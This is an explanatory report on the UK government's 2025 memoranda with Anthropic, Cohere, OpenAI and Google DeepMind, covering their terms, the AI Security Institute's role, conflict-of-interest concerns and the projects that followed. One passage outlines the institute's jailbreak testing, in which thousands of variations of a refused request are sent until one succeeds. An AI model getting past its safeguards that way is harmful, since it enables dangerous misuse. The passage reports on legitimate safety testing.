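# UK government memoranda with AI companies that combine AI security research with investment and public-service deals

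## What are these memoranda, and who stands behind them?

In 2025 the British government signed memoranda of understanding with four companies that build large AI models: Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together, and these four are voluntary and have no legal force. Each covers uses for the company's products in public services, benefits for the British economy, and the company's cooperation with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Each memorandum therefore involves the government as a possible customer of the company, a promoter of its investment and the examiner of its models.

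### Four signings in ten months

The first memorandum was with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is dated 13 February 2025 and signed by Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Fortune (2025) described the deal as a first for the government and noted that it was not exclusive, since ministers planned similar deals with other leading AI companies.

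The next memorandum was with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses. The UK government published *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) on 16 June without naming any signatories. It was also part of diplomacy between the UK and Canada. According to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*, Canada signed a memorandum with Cohere too, as part of a set of joint announcements by the two countries on subjects from quantum communications to biomanufacturing.

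The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* came out on 21 July 2025. It has no signature block either, but according to the government's press release, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, Kyle and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it that day.

By December Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle, and she signed the next memorandum with Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December, is the most formal of the four. The other party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, and the agreement runs for 36 months, while the other three have no end date. Its full title ends with "and security", which the earlier titles lack.

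The government has continued to sign these memoranda. *Government Departments* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the junior minister Kanishka Narayan, added the chipmaker NVIDIA to the list of companies with AI memoranda. In June 2026 Narayan signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (UK government, 2026) with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. Like the earlier memoranda, it combines public services with institute research.

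### What a memorandum can do without legal force

British officials use the term "memorandum of understanding" for several kinds of document. *Cross-departmental Memorandums of Understanding*, UK government guidance on cloud computing, defines it in general terms as a non-legally binding agreement between two parties that shows "intended common actions". Memoranda between states contain political commitments but no legal ones, according to the UK Parliament's guide to procedure.

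The government's central purchasing body uses some memoranda with technology suppliers to secure discounts for public-sector customers through the state's buying power, according to Crown Commercial Service's *Technology Memorandums of Understanding*. The four AI memoranda, by contrast, contain no prices. Narayan (2025), in *OpenAI*, told Parliament that the OpenAI memorandum gives no access to public data and does not commit the government to any spending. When asked in March 2026 whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had agreed to any specific, measurable deliverables, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government had signed "to support industry cooperation" and pointed to the published texts. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal* reported that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee,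 had already called the OpenAI memorandum "very thin on detail".

Such a memorandum still has practical effects. Officials have limited time, and a cabinet minister's name on the document gives them a reason to spend some of it on one company's proposals. It also gives the company's staff a reason to ask for a meeting. The Australian government, whose national AI plan provides for similar arrangements, says fairly openly that these arrangements signal an intent to collaborate, build relationships and help to move the plan along.

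A signing is also a public endorsement. When Kyle announced the OpenAI deal, he said that the government's aims for AI "can't be achieved without companies like OpenAI". It is hard to say how much such an endorsement helps a company's later sales. All four texts state that they do not prejudice future procurement or do not advantage the company in it, and the department told Computing that any purchase would have to follow the usual processes. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a campaign group on technology and rights, was unpersuaded and accused Kyle of putting "the big tech fox in charge of the henhouse".

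### The institute

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and three heads of AI companies, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star. Sunak recalled the three men telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. He announced the new body that November at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and later told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework."

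The AI Security Institute tests models before and after release. It says it studies, among other things, how much models can help with cyber attacks, how well their safeguards prevent misuse, whether they behave as their developers intend, and whether they could evade human control or manipulate people. Much of the work on safeguards involves trying to break them. Members of one team ask a chatbot for something it should refuse, such as instructions for making anthrax. When it refuses, they use an algorithm to send thousands of variations of the request until one works. The team then gives the results to the developer, who tries to fix the weakness. The Star reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

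The institute is well funded compared with similar bodies. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Several of the UK institute's leaders came from the companies whose models it examines. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who is also the prime minister's AI adviser, once led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

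The institute has no regulatory power, however. Its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models, and a bad result does not keep a model off the market. Ministers intended this. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the testing was "not a barrier to market access" and was rooted in partnerships with the companies at the frontier. The institute examines models before release with the developer's permission, so a minister who annoys a developer risks losing that access as well as an investment.

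### One department, several jobs

Throughout 2025 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signed the memoranda. Testing was a small part of DSIT's work on AI. The government abolished DSIT in July 2026, and the institute is now part of the Cabinet Office.

The department was also the government's chief promoter of the industry. In January 2025 the government launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to attract AI investment and spread the technology's use. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament listed some of the measures: AI Growth Zones, where data centres get easier planning approval and better access to power; at least a twentyfold increase in the country's own computing capacity for AI by 2030; and a council of energy and technology leaders co-chaired by the Technology Secretary. In the same statement, ministers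 gave the plan's principles as shared economic prosperity, improved public services and increased personal opportunities. The Anthropic memorandum repeats these principles almost word for word, which is good evidence that it was meant to serve the plan.

DSIT also ran digital government, which made it a customer for AI. Its Incubator for AI builds tools for civil servants, and it wrote a commercial strategy to guide public bodies in buying AI. The government already had a commercial relationship with OpenAI when Kyle and Altman signed their memorandum, which added a statement of ambition. OpenAI's models then powered several tools in Humphrey, the civil service's AI assistant, including one that sorts public responses to government consultations.

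The investment side of the department negotiated at least two of the memoranda. The government called the Anthropic partnership "the work of the UK's new Sovereign AI unit", and OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) lists the Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda among that unit's activities. The unit is a fund inside government, set up to invest in British computing infrastructure, models and AI companies, and chaired by James Wise, a venture capitalist at Balderton Capital. The published Cohere and Google DeepMind texts do not name the unit that negotiated them. The AI Security Institute signed a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* its staff called this an important part of DSIT's broader partnership with the company.

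### From "Safety" to "Security"

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The government announced the new name and the Anthropic memorandum in one press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, on 14 February, the day of Kyle's speech in Munich. In the press release, Amodei said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies, then promised to keep working with the institute on evaluating AI.

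Ministers described the change as a sharper focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle also said that its work "won't change", and in a written statement ten days later, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. He said that other DSIT programmes dealt with bias and discrimination. Kyle (2025) gave Onwurah much the same explanation by letter, and added that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

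Ministers ruled out work on bias and free speech, but the institute still lists control, autonomy, alignment (whether systems do what their makers intend) and societal resilience among its research areas. In Munich, Kyle also warned that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Some journalists saw a retreat. Fortune reported that the institute was no longer watching societal risks, which looks too strong, and that it no longer seemed to focus on the possibility of AI "running amok", which has not been borne out.

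Ministers' reasons for having an institute matter more here than its name. According to the press release, a revitalised institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". Kyle said in Munich that businesses will only use these technologies if they can trust them. That is a respectable argument for rigorous testing, because confidence based on weak tests will not survive the first serious failure. It also gives the testers' own department an interest in favourable results.

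### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone who owes a duty also has an interest that could improperly influence how they carry it out, even if nobody has behaved badly. The conflict is actual if the interest already conflicts with the duty, potential if it might later, and perceived if a reasonable outsider would suspect it, fairly or not.

The familiar conflicts of interest are personal. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute, was an early backer of Anthropic, and The Star reported that he sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict. Selling cost him a large gain, since Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and a $900 billion valuation was in prospect by May 2026.

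The memoranda raise a different problem, an organisational conflict of interest. It arises because one department has several roles, so it would remain even if every official were scrupulous. The department cannot simply give up those roles, as Hogarth sold his shares. It has a duty to test a company's models and report candidly on their risks, but it is also a buyer that wants the product to work and part of a government that wants the company's data centres and jobs.

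Do those interests conflict with that duty in principle? If so, do rules and divisions inside government contain the conflict? Has the conflict changed any test, publication or decision? Each question needs a different kind of evidence, because a department with a conflict in principle can still produce honest tests, and even perfect rules don't prove that nobody softened a report.

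## What do the four texts promise, clause by clause?

Each of the four memoranda takes a few minutes to read. Most of their sentences list topics that the government and a company will discuss, and only a few specify something that either side will provide. All four begin with AI's potential and end with a disclaimer or general terms.

| | Anthropic (February 2025) | Cohere (June 2025) | OpenAI (July 2025) | Google DeepMind (December 2025) |
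|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore how AI could improve citizens' online access to government information and services | Explore tools for civil servants; possible pilots across departments | Identify uses throughout government and the private sector | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer; seek to develop a version of Gemini for England's national curriculum |
| Infrastructure or investment | "Securing the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure" | No clause | Possible "participation in AI Growth Zones"; possible research infrastructure | Support for the launch of automated laboratories |
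| Science and talent | Explore scientific uses; tools for start-ups and universities; data on AI use | Model access and expert support for research fellows | Possible skills workshops; resources for developers and start-ups | Priority access for scientists to named AI tools; work on datasets |
| Defence | No clause | Separate section on adoption in defence | One of several possible areas of work | No defence clause, but work on national cyber resilience |
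| Security research | "will continue their research collaboration" | "may include exploring research collaborations" | "may include expanding the existing partnership" | "priority technical access" to frontier models; joint research |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Procurement terms | Does not prejudice future decisions | Does not prejudice future decisions | Does not prejudice future decisions | No advantage or disadvantage in competitions; no financial commitments; a sentence on organisational conflict of interest |

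### Reading the verbs

The memoranda are not binding, so their verbs are the best available guide to how firmly each side meant a promise. British officials use set substitutes for treaty terms in non-binding documents. A table of British practice hosted by the Council of Europe lists "will" for "shall", "commitments" for "obligations" and "participants" for "parties". DSIT followed this convention loosely. The Cohere and Google DeepMind memoranda use "parties" for the two sides, but the department mostly kept to "will". "Shall" appears only twice in the four texts, both times in the Google DeepMind terms on data protection, where the law binds the two sides anyway.

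Promises that use "will" vary in strength. In the UK government's memorandum with Cohere, the company "will provide" research fellows with access to its latest models, and an outsider could check whether it did. In the same document, Cohere and DSIT "will partner to explore" how AI tools could help civil servants, which a couple of meetings would satisfy. Sentences built on "may", "might" or "could" are weaker still and only list ideas. The OpenAI memorandum relies on these most heavily. Its sections on adoption, infrastructure and technical information each open with a sentence of joint intent and then list what the work "may include".

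The specific promises come mostly from the companies. In the Anthropic text, the government says it will prioritise public needs, privacy and trust, and in the Google DeepMind text, DSIT says it intends to follow procurement law. Neither promise requires anything new of the government. In the Cohere and OpenAI texts, the government promises only things it will do jointly with the company.

### Public services

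Anthropic's clause on public services is the narrowest. It covers how citizens reach government information and services online, with the stated aim of developing good practice for using frontier AI in the public sector. Cohere's clause covers the work of officials, such as administration and analysing data in areas like health. It mentions possible pilots with the Incubator for AI and the Government Digital Service, which builds government websites and shared online services.

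OpenAI's clause is the broadest. It covers the private sector as well as government, with possible projects across departments in justice, defence and security, and education technology. The UK government and OpenAI call these "sovereign solutions to the UK's hardest problems", but they use "sovereign" in an unusual sense. Elsewhere in the document, building sovereign AI means that Britain continues to do critical research and takes an active part in developing the technology, even if it relies on an American supplier.

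Only the Google DeepMind memorandum names a product for departments to use. The company and its sister business Google Cloud will "explore" an offer called Gemini for Government, named after Google's family of AI models. Google DeepMind will also "seek to develop" a version of Gemini for the national curriculum in England that meets the government's expectations for safety in education. It "may offer engineering expertise" to departments and to the Incubator for AI. Such help can give a supplier an advantage over rivals when a department later invites bids, which may be why this memorandum has longer procurement terms than the others.

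### Data centres

None of the four memoranda contains a sum of money or the words "data centre". *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*, Bathgate's July 2025 article for the technology publication ITPro, overstates what the companies signed when it says that each of the government's memoranda opened the possibility of further investment in Britain's AI infrastructure.

OpenAI's memorandum comes closest to promising a data centre. The company will work with DSIT to "identify potential routes" to the infrastructure that the AI Opportunities Action Plan calls for, and this may include "exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones". Those zones are meant to host data centres, but participation could mean building one, renting space in someone else's or running a training scheme nearby, and OpenAI promises only to explore it.

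The data centres appear in the press release, where the UK government said that the partnership set out plans to "explore investing in UK AI infrastructure like data centres", and that OpenAI could look to invest in the growth zones. The release, issued the same day, described "participation" as investment. Altman supplied a quotation for it, but it is better evidence of what ministers hoped for than of what OpenAI had agreed to consider.

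DSIT did not object to the phrase in general, since six weeks earlier it had signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI and Advanced Connectivity* (2025). That memorandum lists building and using data centres for telecommunications research among the things NVIDIA's support would help universities do.

The other three texts offer less. Anthropic's has one line about securing the supply chain for advanced AI and "the UK's future infrastructure", in a list of subjects the two sides intend to explore. It doesn't say what Anthropic would supply, build or pay for. Cohere's introduction mentions high-quality jobs and the company's commitment to Britain, but the document has no infrastructure clause.

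For Google DeepMind, the infrastructure consists of automated laboratories, in which robots run experiments under AI direction. The company and DSIT will "work together to support the launch" of these facilities and will deal with practical obstacles to setting them up. The text gives no number, place or date. Here too the announcement went further. In the UK government's press release of 11 December 2025, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, ministers said that Google DeepMind would open its first British automated laboratory in 2026 and concentrate on new superconducting materials. They also cited a £5 billion investment that Google had announced months earlier, before President Trump's state visit.

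Neither the laboratory nor the £5 billion depends on the memorandum, though a reader of the press release could easily credit both to it. In a parliamentary answer, *Google*, Lloyd (2025) described the laboratory as an independent project that Google DeepMind funds in full and the government has no part in running.

### Science, talent and defence

Google DeepMind promises more on science than the other three. British researchers "will receive priority access" to its newest scientific tools, including AI co-scientist, which helps generate hypotheses; AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA; AlphaEvolve; and WeatherNext. According to the press release, DSIT and the company will decide together how priority access works. The company will also help identify which scientific datasets Britain should prepare for AI, in fields such as fusion energy. That could serve British scientists and Google DeepMind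 equally well, since both need good data.

Cohere's equivalent is support for two DSIT fellowship programmes. One trains researchers from other disciplines to use AI on a problem in their own field, and the other brings AI researchers from abroad to work in Britain. Fellows are to get the model access mentioned above, along with expert support.

Anthropic's clauses on science are looser. The UK government and the company intend to explore scientific uses of AI that build on Anthropic's capabilities and Britain's strengths in research and "data assets", though the text does not give the company access to any data. They also plan to use the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use its models, to understand how AI is entering the economy. This would make Anthropic a source of evidence for economic policy as well as a possible supplier.

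The four texts differ on defence. Anthropic's does not mention it. OpenAI's lists it as a possible area of work. Google DeepMind's has no defence clause, though it covers ways to find and fix cyber threats on a national scale. Cohere's has a section on defence, under which the company and the government will exchange good practice and explore the "ambitious, safe, and responsible" use of AI in the field. This might include "informing the development of policy positions". The sentence does not specify whose positions, but the natural reading is that Cohere could help shape government policy on a technology it sells.

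In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Lord Vallance (2025) told Parliament that the agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere were meant to ensure "resilient access" to the companies' capabilities and influence over their development. But no clause in those three texts guarantees the government continued access to a model or gives it a say in how a company builds one.

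### What each company offers the institute

Google DeepMind makes the firmest promise on security. It will give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models, while no company in the other three memoranda offers the institute access to its models. Google DeepMind will also deepen its work with the institute through "enhanced technical information exchange" on what frontier models can do, including signs that AI progress is accelerating, effects on the economy and new security risks. The two will do joint research on safety, security and society's resilience to AI.

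The memorandum doesn't define "priority" or "technical access". "Priority" could mean earlier access than other outside researchers get, or quicker answers to requests. "Technical access" could mean anything from an ordinary connection with higher usage limits to a version of the model without its safeguards, which is far more useful for finding out what the model can do at its worst. The memorandum also doesn't give a date by which the institute should receive a model, and it offers the access for joint research without mentioning independent examination.

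Anthropic's promise is also firmly worded, but the commitment is modest. Through their existing partnership, the company and the institute "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI, and will work together to reduce those risks. This confirms what they were already doing and adds nothing identifiable. The promise is valuable if the existing collaboration was deep, but readers can't tell from the text whether it was.

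The OpenAI and Cohere clauses are the weakest. OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks. This work "may include" a larger partnership with the institute, a new programme for sharing technical information and joint work on safeguards. The press release was again firmer than the memorandum. According to its summary, the initiative "will also see OpenAI share more technical information" with the institute, whereas the memorandum lists this only as a possibility.

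Cohere and the government will work together on the science and standards of AI security, to benefit both the public and "the UK AI industry". That may include "exploring research collaborations" with the institute, so even the exploring is optional. Cohere was more definite that the fellows will have its latest models, but nothing in the text offers those models to the institute.

The difference could have innocent explanations. Cohere makes models for businesses, and officials may have been less worried about them than about the most powerful general-purpose systems. OpenAI already had a partnership with the institute and may have seen no need to restate it. Still, the wording shows that a non-binding memorandum can include a plain promise of access when both sides want one.

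### What the texts leave out

None of the four texts commits a company to letting the institute test a model before its release. The word "testing" does not appear in any of them, which is odd for documents about cooperation with a body best known for testing. The only form of "evaluate" is in OpenAI's infrastructure section, in a phrase about Britain's ability to train, evaluate and deploy new models.

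The American government has described its own agreements quite differently. In August 2024 the institute's counterpart within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for receiving major new models before and after their public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that provide for "pre-deployment evaluations", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

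Three of the four companies that signed with Britain have accepted terms of this kind from another government. A framework for access does not commit them to submit every model, and NIST's announcements may overstate the agreements, as press releases in Britain overstated the British memoranda. But the companies were evidently willing to address the subject.

Pre-deployment access is most likely absent from the British texts because the two sides dealt with it elsewhere. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, published in October 2026, reported that the institute receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers. The four memoranda do not include such access, so a company that withheld a new model would not contradict them.

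The texts have no terms on publication either. They do not settle whether the institute may publish what it finds, whether the company may see a report first or ask for changes, or whether either side may keep a result secret. Google DeepMind's text has rules for shared data, but they concern privacy law and personal data, which have little to do with a finding that a model helps people write malicious software. According to the AI Security Institute, its separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind provides for shared data and joint publications. One of the first subjects of that research is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, for signs that it is not doing what its makers intend. Joint publication suits such research, but a joint paper needs both sides to agree, so it does not settle what happens when the institute wants to publish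 a test result that the company dislikes.

The last omission is a procedure for acting on the institute's findings. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts come closest, since under them the two sides would work to "mitigate" the risk if the institute found, for example, that a model gave dangerous help with a biological weapon. No text obliges the company to fix the fault, delay the release or tell anyone else, and none obliges the government to reconsider a purchase. When a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would ensure safety evaluation in the Google DeepMind partnership, Lloyd pointed to data protection law, the government's ethics framework for data and departments' own checks on the AI they use. None of these is part of the memorandum, and she did not say that the institute's findings would affect what departments use.

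Voluntary memoranda can include measurable targets, so their legal form does not fully explain why the OpenAI deal has none. Computing noted in July 2025 that the deal contained no metrics or other way to judge success, and attributed this to its voluntary, non-binding status. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Cisco on AI opportunities* (2026), with the American maker of network equipment, is just as voluntary and runs to several pages of targets. Cisco aims for up to 8,000 hours of staff volunteering over four years and at least 60 work placements for university students. A joint steering committee reviews the main local project every quarter, and a second group writes progress reports.

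A memorandum can be specific about security research too. The UK government's memorandum with ElevenLabs, the synthetic-voice company, describes controlled studies of whether people can tell an AI-generated voice from a human one. The four memoranda with the large model developers are vague by choice. There may have been good reasons for this, since research plans change quickly and a published test schedule would reveal when a company meant to release its next model.

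### The procurement terms

The Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI memoranda end with almost the same two sentences. The first states that the memorandum is voluntary, not legally binding and "without prejudice to any binding agreements". The second states, in the Anthropic and OpenAI versions, that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions"; Cohere's version omits the stray "against". This evidently means that signing does not decide in advance what the government will buy.

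Google DeepMind's general terms are longer and more carefully worded. The memorandum lasts 36 months, until about December 2028. DSIT intends to run any future procurement lawfully. Participation will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind or its affiliates in any current or future competition. The mention of affiliates matters because Google Cloud, which would help supply Gemini for Government, is part of the same group. The memorandum does not oblige either side to make a commercial agreement, and it creates no financial commitments.

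In a sentence with no parallel in the other three texts, DSIT and Google DeepMind say they do not intend to do anything that could create "an organisational conflict of interest in relation to any future procurements". This addresses the risk that the partnership could distort a competition for a contract, but does not mention the risk that a commercial relationship could affect the institute's view of a model. How much protection any of these disclaimers gives depends on procurement law and the government's internal rules.

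The longer terms have not become standard. Ministers' press release on the Google DeepMind deal replaced them with the usual short disclaimer and a few added words about financial commitments. The ElevenLabs memorandum, published six months later, also combines public services with institute research, but it uses the short form again and omits the sentence on conflicts. Google's lawyers may have asked for the longer terms, but the published documents do not show who proposed them.

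### How tightly the documents tie the roles together

All four memoranda cover both the state's commercial role and its assessment role. In the three whose signatories are public, the same Secretary of State signed for both the public-service work and the institute's work. There was no formal need to combine the two roles. The memorandum with Cisco, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025) and its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Synthesia on AI opportunities* (2026), with a British company that makes AI video, have no clause on the institute. These companies may have had less to offer the institute's researchers. But Google DeepMind signed a separate research memorandum with the institute at the time of its main one, so a separate document was possible even for a developer of frontier models.

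No clause in any of the four texts makes a purchase depend on a test result, or makes the institute's access depend on a purchase, an investment or a favourable report. On the wording alone, Google DeepMind could sell nothing to the government and still owe the institute priority technical access, and the government could adopt Gemini across Whitehall even after the institute had found serious faults in it.

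The Anthropic text comes closest to linking the security work to the rest of the deal. Under it, the company and DSIT will reduce the risks of AI "to enable the significant AI opportunities", which makes security work a means to wider use of the technology. This states a purpose but does not require the institute to reach any particular conclusion. OpenAI's clause on public services makes the link in the other direction, by saying that any deployment the two sides explore should be in line with British safety standards and guidelines. It gives the institute no role in deciding whether a product meets them.

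The absence of a condition is evidence against the suspicion that a company promised investment in exchange for lenient treatment, but it is weak evidence, because two parties who wanted such a bargain would be unlikely to publish it. The absence also means that, at least on paper, the government did not use its buying power to obtain the tests that the institute has no legal right to demand.

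## What investment and public-service work followed?

In his 18 March 2026 answer about measurable deliverables, Narayan named two projects but gave no targets or dates. Anthropic was developing an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, and OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice "to support businesses with AI innovation". He also mentioned the companies' work with the AI Security Institute. He named no public-service project for Google DeepMind, whose memorandum was then three months old.

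A named project may still be far from a working service. The table therefore lists separately what each memorandum promised, what the company or ministers later announced, any known contracts, and what had been delivered by December 2026, as far as public statements show.

| Project | Promised in the memorandum | Announced | Contracted | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK assistant (Anthropic) | Explore better online access to government services | January 2026 | DSIT selected Anthropic; no price announced | In development in March 2026; pilot due that year |
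| Ministry of Justice work (OpenAI) | Justice listed as a possible area | Named by a minister in March 2026 | Minister gave no terms | Under way in March 2026 |
| Stargate UK data centres (OpenAI) | Explore taking part in AI Growth Zones | September 2025 | OpenAI undertook only to explore renting chips | Nothing; paused in April 2026 |
| Automated laboratory (Google DeepMind) | Support the launch | December 2025 | None with the state; the company funds it | Due to open in 2026; opening not confirmed |
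| Gemini for Government and for the curriculum (Google DeepMind) | Explore one, seek to develop the other | December 2025 | No commitment to buy | No launch confirmed |
| Pilots, fellowships and defence work (Cohere) | Possible pilots; model access for fellows; explore defence uses | None identified | None identified | None identified |

### Anthropic and the GOV.UK assistant

In January 2026 Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot an assistant powered by Claude. The assistant will first help people look for work, find training and understand what support they can get. Anthropic calls it "agentic", meaning that it should guide people through government processes and direct them to the right service, as well as answer questions. It will remember earlier conversations so that jobseekers don't have to start again on every visit, and users will control what it remembers.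 DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* says that use will be entirely optional and describes jobseekers as the first group, with other "crucial life moments" as possible later uses.

Of the projects that followed the four memoranda, this one has the clearest link to the text, because it falls within the public-services clause of Anthropic's memorandum. Anthropic says the project builds on the memorandum and is one of the first major outcomes of its work with DSIT since the signing. Anthropic has an interest in making the memorandum look productive, but the project matches the clause closely enough to make the company's claim credible.

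It is unclear how DSIT chose Anthropic. "Selected" could mean that Anthropic won a competition or that DSIT awarded it the contract directly. Anthropic's announcement does not mention the price, the contract length or any rivals that DSIT considered. By then, the two sides had spent almost a year discussing how to bring AI into government services. A competitor could reasonably regard that as a head start, even though the memorandum says it does not prejudice procurement.

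Public spending records are a poor guide to how much the government pays AI companies, because DSIT has bought some of its AI through intermediaries. DSIT's *API Access OpenRouter* (2025), a contract notice, records a one-year deal worth £104,000 before tax for access to AI models through OpenRouter's platform. The Government Digital Service bought AI coding assistants in a similar way, awarding the reseller Softcat £700,000 for six months of licences for software teams across the public sector (GDS, 2026). A search of contract notices for an AI company's name would miss such purchases, so finding no contract with Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't show that the government pays them little.

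Anthropic's engineers will work with civil servants at the Government Digital Service throughout the project so that the government can eventually maintain the system itself. If this works, the government will need fewer of Anthropic's staff, but it will still need Claude unless the service's developers build the assistant so that they can replace Claude with another company's model.

Anthropic also cited the institute in its announcement, saying that the safeguards and evaluation methods they develop together inform how it deploys Claude in the public sector. The company thus presents its work with the government's evaluators as a reason to trust a product the government is adopting.

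DSIT expected the pilot to begin later in 2026, and in March Narayan said that Anthropic was still developing the assistant. Public statements do not make clear whether the pilot started on time. Two other government projects are easy to confuse with the assistant. The first is GOV.UK Chat, which the Government Digital Service officially launched in its phone app in May 2026. Hargrove (2026) reported in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* that more than 7,800 people had used it since a quiet release in March, and that it had handled over 15,000 questions. GOV.UK Chat answers questions from official guidance, while the Anthropic assistant is supposed to give tailored advice and help people complete a process.

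The second is a jobs project in Liverpool. In the Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026), published on 20 November, ministers announced AI tools to guide people aged 16 to 24 into work, apprenticeships and training. That is close to the assistant's first purpose, but the government's own Incubator for AI will build these tools with local councils from January 2027. The tools will be publicly owned, and trained advisers will decide what support each person gets. The government is therefore pursuing AI help for jobseekers in more than one way, which limits its dependence on Anthropic's version.

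### OpenAI in government and in London

Narayan's single sentence about the Ministry of Justice is hard to interpret. A connection to the OpenAI memorandum is plausible because the memorandum lists justice among the possible areas of work, but supporting businesses is an odd description of a project in the department that runs courts and prisons. He didn't say how many officials there use OpenAI's products, what the ministry pays or what result it expects.

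OpenAI was already a supplier to the government, through the Humphrey tools, before the memorandum was signed. On the day of the signing, OpenAI (2025) said that the government had also used its models to build a chatbot that helped thousands of small businesses find advice from GOV.UK. The government therefore already had an interest in these products working well.

OpenAI had also been growing in London since 2023, when it opened its first office outside the United States there. By July 2025 the office had more than 100 staff. OpenAI has since announced that London will be its largest research hub outside the United States. In another answer of 18 March 2026, Narayan dated this announcement to February 2025, before the memorandum. That looks like a mistake, because ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*, published in April 2026, dates it to February 2026,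 and in July 2025 OpenAI was still promising to give details of its expansion later. Lloyd (2026), in *Capital Investment*, told the House of Lords at the end of April that OpenAI had also recently announced a large permanent office in London.

The memorandum may have encouraged all this, and ministers had asked for it. But OpenAI was already hiring researchers in London and did not need an agreement with the government to rent a bigger office.

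### The data centres that OpenAI paused

Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building very large data centres. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), published on 16 September, announced a British version with NVIDIA and Nscale, a British company that builds and runs data centres. OpenAI wrote that the project followed the memorandum it had signed two months earlier. Stargate UK would let OpenAI's models run on computers in Britain for customers to whom legal jurisdiction matters, such as public services, banks and national security bodies. It would use several sites, including Cobalt Park in the newly designated North East AI Growth Zone.

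OpenAI committed to less than the plan suggested. It said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs (the processors that train and run AI models) in the first quarter of 2026, and might later increase this to 31,000. This meant that Nscale would install the computers and OpenAI would consider renting them.

On 9 April 2026, nine days after that quarter ended, OpenAI said it was pausing the project. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would "continue to explore Stargate UK" and would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. By then, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*, nobody had applied for planning permission for new data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park or started building any.

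Some later reports described this as a withdrawal, including the Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, a Bloomberg report from July 2026. OpenAI's own statement supports only a pause. In October, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* reported that OpenAI had not taken the NVIDIA chips it had lined up, but said it was still exploring the project. In practice there is little difference between a pause and a withdrawal, because OpenAI had publicly committed only to exploring the idea and could do that for years without renting any chips.

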